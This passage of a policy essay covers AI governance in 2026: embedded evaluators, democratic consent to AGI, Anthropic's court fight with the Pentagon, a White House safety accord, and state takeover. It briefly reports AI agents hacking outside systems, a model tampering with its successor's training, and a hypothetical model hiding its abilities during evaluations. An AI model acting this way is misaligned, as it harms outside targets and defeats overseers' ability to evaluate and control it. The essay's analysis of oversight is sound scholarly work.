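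Anthropic has some protection from its investors because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose. Anthropic's public listing also makes it liable for misleading investors, which gives it more reason to be candid about risks to the share price. Securities law does less to protect everyone else from the risks they face. It is too early to say how Anthropic will respond to these pressures. The first serious evidence will come when a safety finding conflicts with releasing a model that shareholders are waiting for.

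### What embedded evaluators have done so far

Developers' main answer to the trust problem is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with employee-like access. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators as the first step of his plan for slowing AI. Their role is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and called on governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators too.

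The case for evaluators working inside the company is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and controls as on the model. For example, the company's monitoring may not cover every internal use of the model.

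Within a week of the essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It conceded that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has its own stake in the industry's success.

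In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR and named SecureBio as another evaluator. The company said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

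METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on November 5. It had begun the work on August 12, a month before Amodei's pledge, so the work was not solely a result of the pledge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

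The public learned that Anthropic was less sure about how much AI was speeding up its research than its public statement suggested, and would not have learned this from the company. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

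That difference matters because developers base safety decisions on thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can check only part of this. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence that Anthropic redacted, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the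 details were commercially sensitive. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. That report had a different subject, but the comparison suggests that secrecy will grow as the evidence becomes more valuable to rivals.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman pledged in September. The terms for Apollo Research are comparable to those for METR at Anthropic.

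| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, including a list of questions Apollo could not assess |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls into agreed categories | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because it is unfavourable |

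Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

### Whether evaluators without state power can stay independent

Karpf thinks the comparison with banks fails. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government put them there and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites have no such backing, and he expects the company to capture them through pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who sits among its employees, does similar work and earns about $80,000 will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry matches the salaries instead, the evaluators will depend on it for their income. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved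 the energy company Enron's accounts before its collapse.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

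The best reply to the concern that Anthropic has captured METR starts with METR's published work. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. A few months later, after Anthropic gave it more access, METR questioned whether the company had crossed its own threshold. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish either finding. METR also takes no fee from Anthropic, whereas Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

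Enron is an awkward example for Karpf. US law already required listed companies to have outside auditors, so Arthur Andersen had the state's backing. It failed anyway because Enron chose and paid it. Legal force is therefore not enough without independent funding. METR has some independent funding but no legal force, and a good law would need to provide both.

This reply shows that METR has been an honest witness, but not that it could stop anything. Apollo Research, which has an interest in the success of embedded evaluations, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. Anthropic has set itself a December 15 deadline to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. If it asks for a law preventing developers, including itself, from ending that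 access, it will answer much of Karpf's objection. The industry's record on such laws is mixed. In Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states.

### Whether a democracy should permit AGI at all

Evaluators can tell the public how a developer is building AGI, but they can't give the developer permission to build it. In *AGI and Democracy*, Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They raise the question early because the companies expect to build AGI within two to five years, and even some of the most sceptical researchers don't rule it out this decade. If the public waits for certainty, developers may make the decision first.

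Developers tend to answer the narrower question of how the technology should be used, rather than whether it should be built. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which assumes that the technology will exist.

Democracies do refuse permission for some technologies. A company can't sell a new drug or run a nuclear power station without approval, and many countries forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. Unlike a new drug, AGI could also leave voters unable to reverse a decision they regretted. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, voters might keep their formal rights but lose the means of enforcing them.

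There are two serious arguments against refusing AGI. The first is that refusal also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and AGI might bring many such cures sooner. Societies also accepted the printing press and the internet without voting on either. The second argument is that if one country refuses, another may build AGI instead, and the first country's citizens would still bear the risk but lose control over the technology.

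The argument from cures shows that rejecting AGI would mean giving up large benefits. It doesn't show that a company should be the one to weigh that loss, since patients and their families can vote. The argument about other countries is stronger, because it suggests that voters may not be able to choose a world without AGI. But a legislature can consider that too. It has access to intelligence about foreign projects that a company lacks, and unlike a company, it can negotiate with foreign governments.

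### What the public has asked for

In October 2025, more than 700 prominent people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and has public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Donald Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. A developer could meet the safety condition completely through good engineering and still lack public support, which is a matter of legitimacy.

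The statement covers superintelligence, not AGI, so a developer could build AGI without breaching it. That distinction would matter little if the AGI began improving itself within months. The statement's 700 well-known signatories, like a company's board, were also not elected by the public.

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 US adults, half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned. That spring, Gallup had asked more than 3,000 US adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, and 9% chose speed.

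The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that published the October statement, asked a more direct question in a survey of 2,000 US adults that autumn. Of those surveyed, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban, and the institute is not neutral. Gallup's result is more reliable, though its question was about rules and didn't mention AGI. All three polls are more than a year old, and none covered whether people would accept a slower pace if China did not slow down. They are good evidence that Americans don't want developers to go as fast as they can, but much weaker evidence that Americans want a ban.

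The midterm elections in November 2026 gave Americans a more binding way to express a view. The Democrats won, and Reuters reported that investors worried about whether the result would slow the construction of data centres. But people voting for a member of Congress also weigh prices, immigration and much else, so the result is weak evidence of whether the public consents to AGI.

AI companies and their leaders also put money into the contest. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and made Bores its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. A developer that later asks Congress for permission will be asking some members it helped elect or tried to defeat. That makes the permission less convincing, even if the developer supported the more cautious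 side.

### Pressure from inside the companies

Employees know more than the public about what is coming, and many have asked for outside help. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 people at the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the option to exist in case the technology advanced faster than its developers could keep up with.

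Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so it was hardly a revolt. Support from company leaders makes a government more likely to listen. But signing was easy, because the letter made the US government responsible for acting and required nothing of the companies in the meantime.

In September, Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic and wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but maintained that the company was trying its best.

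Hubinger and Coxon had both worked at Anthropic, and they seem to have differed mainly on whether it was enough for the company to try its best. Learning more about Anthropic's motives wouldn't settle that for outsiders, since Hubinger could be right about the motives and Coxon could still be right to leave. One resignation is limited evidence about how a company behaves, but it does show that an informed insider can accept the danger the company describes and reject the conclusion that the company should therefore carry on. However, employees' views can't stand in for the public's, because employees chose to work on AI and many own shares in their employers.

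### The reply that someone has to decide

A developer might accept all this and still say that nobody knows how to ask humanity what it wants. There is no world election, many people live under governments that wouldn't let them answer freely, and most have never had reason to think about AGI. On this view, someone has to decide, so it might as well be the people who understand the technology.

The difficulty is real even in principle. Suppose that there are three options and three equally large groups of people.

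| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Deploy now | Wait | Never deploy |
| Cautious | Wait | Never deploy | Deploy now |
| Reluctant racers | Never deploy | Deploy now | Wait |

The reluctant racers would prefer that AGI never exist, but if it is coming, they want their own country to have it first. Two-thirds of people prefer deploying now to waiting, two-thirds prefer waiting to never deploying, and two-thirds prefer never deploying to deploying now. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred a different one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

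But this is a problem for every vote on three or more options, and democracies hold such votes anyway. People accept results they dislike because they had a chance to argue, the rules were the same for everyone, and they can try again later. A developer that decides alone offers none of these. Even if someone must decide, it doesn't follow that the developer should, since a legislature, a court or a treaty body could decide instead.

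The example does show how much depends on the default, which is what happens if nobody agrees. A good reason to make waiting the default is that a society that waits can still choose either of the other options later, whereas one that deploys a system it can't control loses the ability to choose again. The exception is when a rival is about to deploy, since waiting may then be irreversible too.

### How much notice, veto or consent is feasible

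Notice is the easiest thing for a developer to offer. It could promise to announce within days that an internal model has crossed a danger threshold, without saying how it built the model. This would be much faster than current practice. METR's doubts about Anthropic's models as of July 15 became public on November 5, almost four months later, which is about as long as AI time horizons now take to double. A warning that late may describe models the company has already surpassed.

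In August 2026 the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. The public therefore doesn't know which models the government examines or what would trigger a review.

A veto would give people a way to act on what they are told. It also requires much less information than a full account of their preferences, because the developer only needs to know whether enough of them object. A developer could pledge not to deploy AGI if its national legislature votes against it within a fixed period. The period would have to be short enough for the developer to keep its lead and long enough for legislators to understand the evidence, and these requirements may conflict. Such a veto would also leave out most of the people affected, since the US Congress, for example, represents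 only about 4% of the world's population.

Getting full consent from everyone is not feasible, but a fair sample of the public could give informed advice. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, let them question experts on all sides, and ask them for a recommendation. In 2021 the Global Assembly did this on climate change with 100 people from around the world. California now runs its own deliberation programme, and Harvard's Ash Center, which published Lazar and Pascal's brief, reports that a new state law aims to make it last. An assembly on AGI could finish within months. Its members would have time to learn what most voters don't know, and unlike the developer's employees, they would have no shares to protect.

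An assembly of a hundred people can't authorise anything on behalf of eight billion, but its advice would make it harder for a developer to claim that it couldn't have known what people wanted, especially if the developer had promised in advance to explain publicly any decision to ignore that advice. A developer could offer the notice and the assembly now, on its own. It could also grant the veto voluntarily, but it could then withdraw the veto when it became inconvenient, so a lasting veto would require a law.

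## What the developer's own government can demand

A lasting public veto would need a law, which only a government can pass. But a government can also urge a leading developer to go faster, refuse it permission to coordinate with rivals, compel its services, restrict its models, or take the project over. During 2026, American officials used or threatened all of these measures except a takeover.

### The five powers and their legal basis

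A government can push a developer to go faster without any legal authority by offering something the developer wants. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists what the Trump administration offered that year, including fewer regulations, support for AI infrastructure and chip manufacturing, and funding that takes account of each state's attitude to AI. A developer can decline, but its rivals will probably accept, so the offer still puts pressure on it.

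The government can block coordination between developers by leaving antitrust law as it is. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A developer may slow down on its own, but if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a court might well count that as such an agreement.

The President would probably use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel a developer's services. The Act lets the President make a company accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work, and deliberate refusal is a crime. Whether the Act can change what a company sells is less clear. Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and a developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms.

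The United States has no federal licence for training or releasing a frontier model. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made companies report their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the order never required any specific test, and it lapsed in January 2025. Officials can still restrict models indirectly, through export controls or by barring agencies and contractors from using them. They can also ask companies to act voluntarily, as the National Security Agency reportedly did in December 2026 when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

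A takeover has the weakest legal basis. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could authorise the seizure of an AI company, but the government would have to compensate the owners, at a cost of about $2.2 trillion for Anthropic at its early-December share price. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a cheaper route through the Defense Production Act, which also lets the President control the distribution of essential materials and services. The President could leave the companies in private hands but direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Experts disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

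The European Union has more power than the US government to restrict models, but much less to compel developers to provide services. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. But the Act excludes military uses, and member states run their own defence. Constantin (2026) observes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon could not happen in the same way in Europe. EU competition law also exempts some agreements between competitors if they benefit consumers enough and restrict competition no more than necessary, so a joint slowdown might be easier to defend legally there.

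In China the five powers are harder to separate. For many kinds of generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment before it can offer them to the public, and a 2017 law obliges every organisation to support state intelligence work. Officials who wanted Chinese developers to slow down together could simply tell them to. A developer that objected would have little chance of winning in court against the central government.

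### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Until early 2026 the Pentagon seemed to be a satisfied customer of Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of blocking prohibited uses.

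In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its two limits on weapons and surveillance. Amodei defended the weapons limit by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. He defended the surveillance limit partly on legal grounds, saying that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

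Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since the label treats a company as a danger to national security and the Act treats it as essential.

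Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. During the negotiations he had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label. He also barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

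The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Citing media reports, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal label, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

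Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had issued the label under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two different courts.

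| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
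| No chance to respond beforehand | Violated due process | Harmless, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Result | Label unlawful | Label stands |

By the time Lin ruled, the Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. Its remaining fear was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, which many other software suppliers could also do. Lin found that the only thing unique to Anthropic was its public disagreement with the Pentagon. She also noted that Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but overturned the attempt to punish Anthropic far beyond its military contracts.

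The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but, as Bot Mutiny reports, held that the 2018 law's definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military could not keep using old versions forever.

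This reading could affect any developer that takes safety seriously. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal denies the user a function. If the government wants that function, the developer may have "manipulated" its product in the majority's sense, even if it did so openly. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the word to cover only deliberate subversion and deceit. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking the label.

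The Pentagon does have a real problem, because a commander needs to know before an operation begins whether a model will do what the plan requires. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. Thayer says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but the Pentagon must be able to make demands of a supplier it depends on. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it justifies the wider ban only if Claude might still reach the military inside a contractor's product. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, whereas the D.C. Circuit allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

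The dispute is unresolved. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was close to completing that move.

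On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, as Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop a week later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

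Anthropic told the court that the label could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. It could evidently bear the risk, since two months after losing in the D.C. Circuit it held the largest initial public offering on record. A smaller developer that relied on military contracts might have had to give in by the February deadline.

### The official answer to the calls for a slowdown

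In September 2026, several of the leading developers asked the government for more restraint. Amodei's plan had three steps. Anthropic could take only the first on its own, by admitting embedded evaluators. In the second, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. In the third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

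The Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown. Bessent said that China would not pause. On September 29, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expected to outdo the Industrial Revolution, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, refused the antitrust relief that would have let the companies slow down together.

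Bessent may be right about China, but the administration had not tested his prediction by offering a pause of its own. It did reach a smaller agreement with China that month, and Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a much smaller step than a slowdown, but it weakens the argument that talks about AI are pointless. Bessent's claim also has little bearing on a pause short enough for American developers to keep their lead.

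The refusal of antitrust relief is more damaging, because it concerns something the companies might have done without any new regulation. Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The Court did not accept as a defence the society's argument that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. Even a sympathetic Justice Department could promise only that it would not prosecute. Customers and rivals could still sue and, if they won, receive three times their losses.

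The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already gives the government a way around this problem. It allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision, and protects them from antitrust claims when they follow those agreements. Officials used this provision during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. To use it for a slowdown, the administration would have to conclude that racing ahead threatened national defence, which is the opposite of its stated view.

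Sacks's position has some merit, because an exemption would let the richest companies in the industry meet and agree on when to release products, as a cartel does. They might use safety as a pretext for keeping prices high. Congress or the administration could reduce that risk by limiting an exemption to pauses that follow a specified test result, have a fixed end date, and are negotiated with officials present. Without any exemption, a worried developer that wants to slow down must do so alone, and the argument for going first makes that look like the most dangerous choice.

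### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to police themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

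Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the accord, set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking outside systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
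- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These measures cover training as well as release, so they could catch a dangerous model while only staff are using it. The board committee lets evaluators report to someone above the managers whose work they criticise.

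The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". No agency can fine a company for ignoring it, and each company's own board makes the final decision on whether it has complied. In September, Amodei had asked for a limit on how fast companies may build more capable models, but none of the four layers sets one.

An example of what can go wrong appeared the same day. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Someone at OpenAI had evidently noticed the danger, so the first two layers may have been partly working, but the executives failed to act on the warnings. A board committee might have made them act, but only if its members were willing to overrule management.

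The signatories and the White House read the accord very differently. Amodei called it "a start". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The text allows either view, because it mentions that the measures might one day become law but commits nobody to passing legislation.

### The leaked bill and the November outline

On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash", safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, although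 Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

In November, Amodei published an outline with five elements: required risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under this outline, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

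The largest difference is when the government could step in. Suppose evaluators find a model hiding some of its abilities during tests, and nobody can explain why. This is alarming, but it doesn't prove a catastrophe is imminent, so under the leaked bill the government would probably lose in court. The company would also hold much of the evidence the government needed. Under the November outline, officials might be able to stop the next training run while evaluators investigated. How much stronger the outline would be than the bill depends on what Congress would count as risky and who would have to prove it.

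The waiting period in Anthropic's proposals could also let a foreign rival catch up if the rival did not have to wait. METR's time horizons double about every 110 days, so a wait of 60 to 90 days gives up between half and four-fifths of a doubling if AI does most of the research. Amodei doesn't regard this risk as a reason to stop altogether, and he still opposes a general pause.

### The charge of regulatory capture

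Axios reported in December, in "AI leaders beg", that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means a company shaping its industry's rules to suit itself. Large companies can often accept expensive rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply. For example, a new company could hardly match what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on evaluation. If every developer had to wait the same number of days, the leader would also stay ahead.

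Anthropic's defenders can point out that the outline covers frontier labs, so a start-up with a small model would escape most of it. OpenAI's Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk also backed the September call for a slowdown, and three direct rivals would be unlikely to support a plan whose main purpose was to help Anthropic. But backing that call did not mean endorsing every detail of the November outline, and they may all gain from keeping newcomers out.

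Amodei's warnings are consistent with what Anthropic told investors. Basu reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus, while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. If Anthropic had invented these dangers to win favourable rules, repeating them to potential shareholders would be risky. But this is limited evidence of sincerity, since companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

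Safety advocates complained that the leaked October bill was too weak, whereas Sacks objects to the November plan as a power grab. Regulatory capture can explain both complaints, because a company might want light federal rules that override stricter state ones. On the available evidence, the charge of capture fits the October bill better than the November plan, which would give officials more power over Anthropic's own training. Congress could settle much of the matter by keeping the restrictions and letting someone other than Anthropic write the parts on state law, evaluators' funding and exemptions for small companies. If Anthropic still supported the result, the charge would look much weaker.

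### Whether the state should take the project over

A government that distrusts developers' promises might prefer to build AGI itself. An elected government has a better claim to decide for its citizens than a company does, and voters can remove it. Developers may also need government help to protect their models from theft by a determined state, according to a finding by the research organisation RAND that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. A single national project would end the race between domestic companies, although it might make the race with other countries worse.

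The research organisation Forethought has weighed a government's greater legitimacy against the danger of concentrating so much power in one place. A state already has an army, police and courts, and a company that controlled AGI would still have to reckon with them. If the state controlled AGI too, few people outside the government could resist a leader who misused that power.

In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth wanted Claude with no contractual limit on mass surveillance of Americans beyond what the law already imposed. The public learned of this because a private company refused, said so openly and sued. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, it would not have needed a supplier's agreement. An official might have objected, but probably in a classified meeting, and no court would have published a 59-page order about it. Legitimacy comes from the whole system of elections, legislatures, courts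 and a free press, so a secret project under the executive would have much less of it than the word "government" suggests.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is wise, but sets out how to make a centralised project less dangerous. Staff would report on their models at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of worrying abilities. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, so that leaders had time to react. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. At each checkpoint the project would need a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to forbid training a new model or expanding an existing one's permissions.

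The proposal also asks leaders to keep open the option of abandoning the race. They would keep estimating how hard alignment is, and would stop racing to build AGI if they found compelling evidence that they could not do it safely. They would need an alternative ready, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants one group to plan for high-stakes diplomacy and another to develop ways to verify that countries keep to an agreement limiting AI.

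This is the hardest part to carry out. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Leaders of such a programme would owe their budgets and careers to the race. The original Manhattan Project carried on after Rotblat's doubts led him to leave, which is not an encouraging precedent. A board with real authority could help, but Trump has fired members of several agencies that Congress meant to be independent, and a president determined to win the race might fire the board's members too.

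A government can gain most of the advantages of a takeover without concentrating power as fully. It could help companies guard their models, pay for evaluators and stop dangerous training, while leaving the models under the control of several private companies. A takeover would make more sense if theft by a foreign state became the main threat, or if developers refused to obey the government's rules.

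### When a developer may refuse

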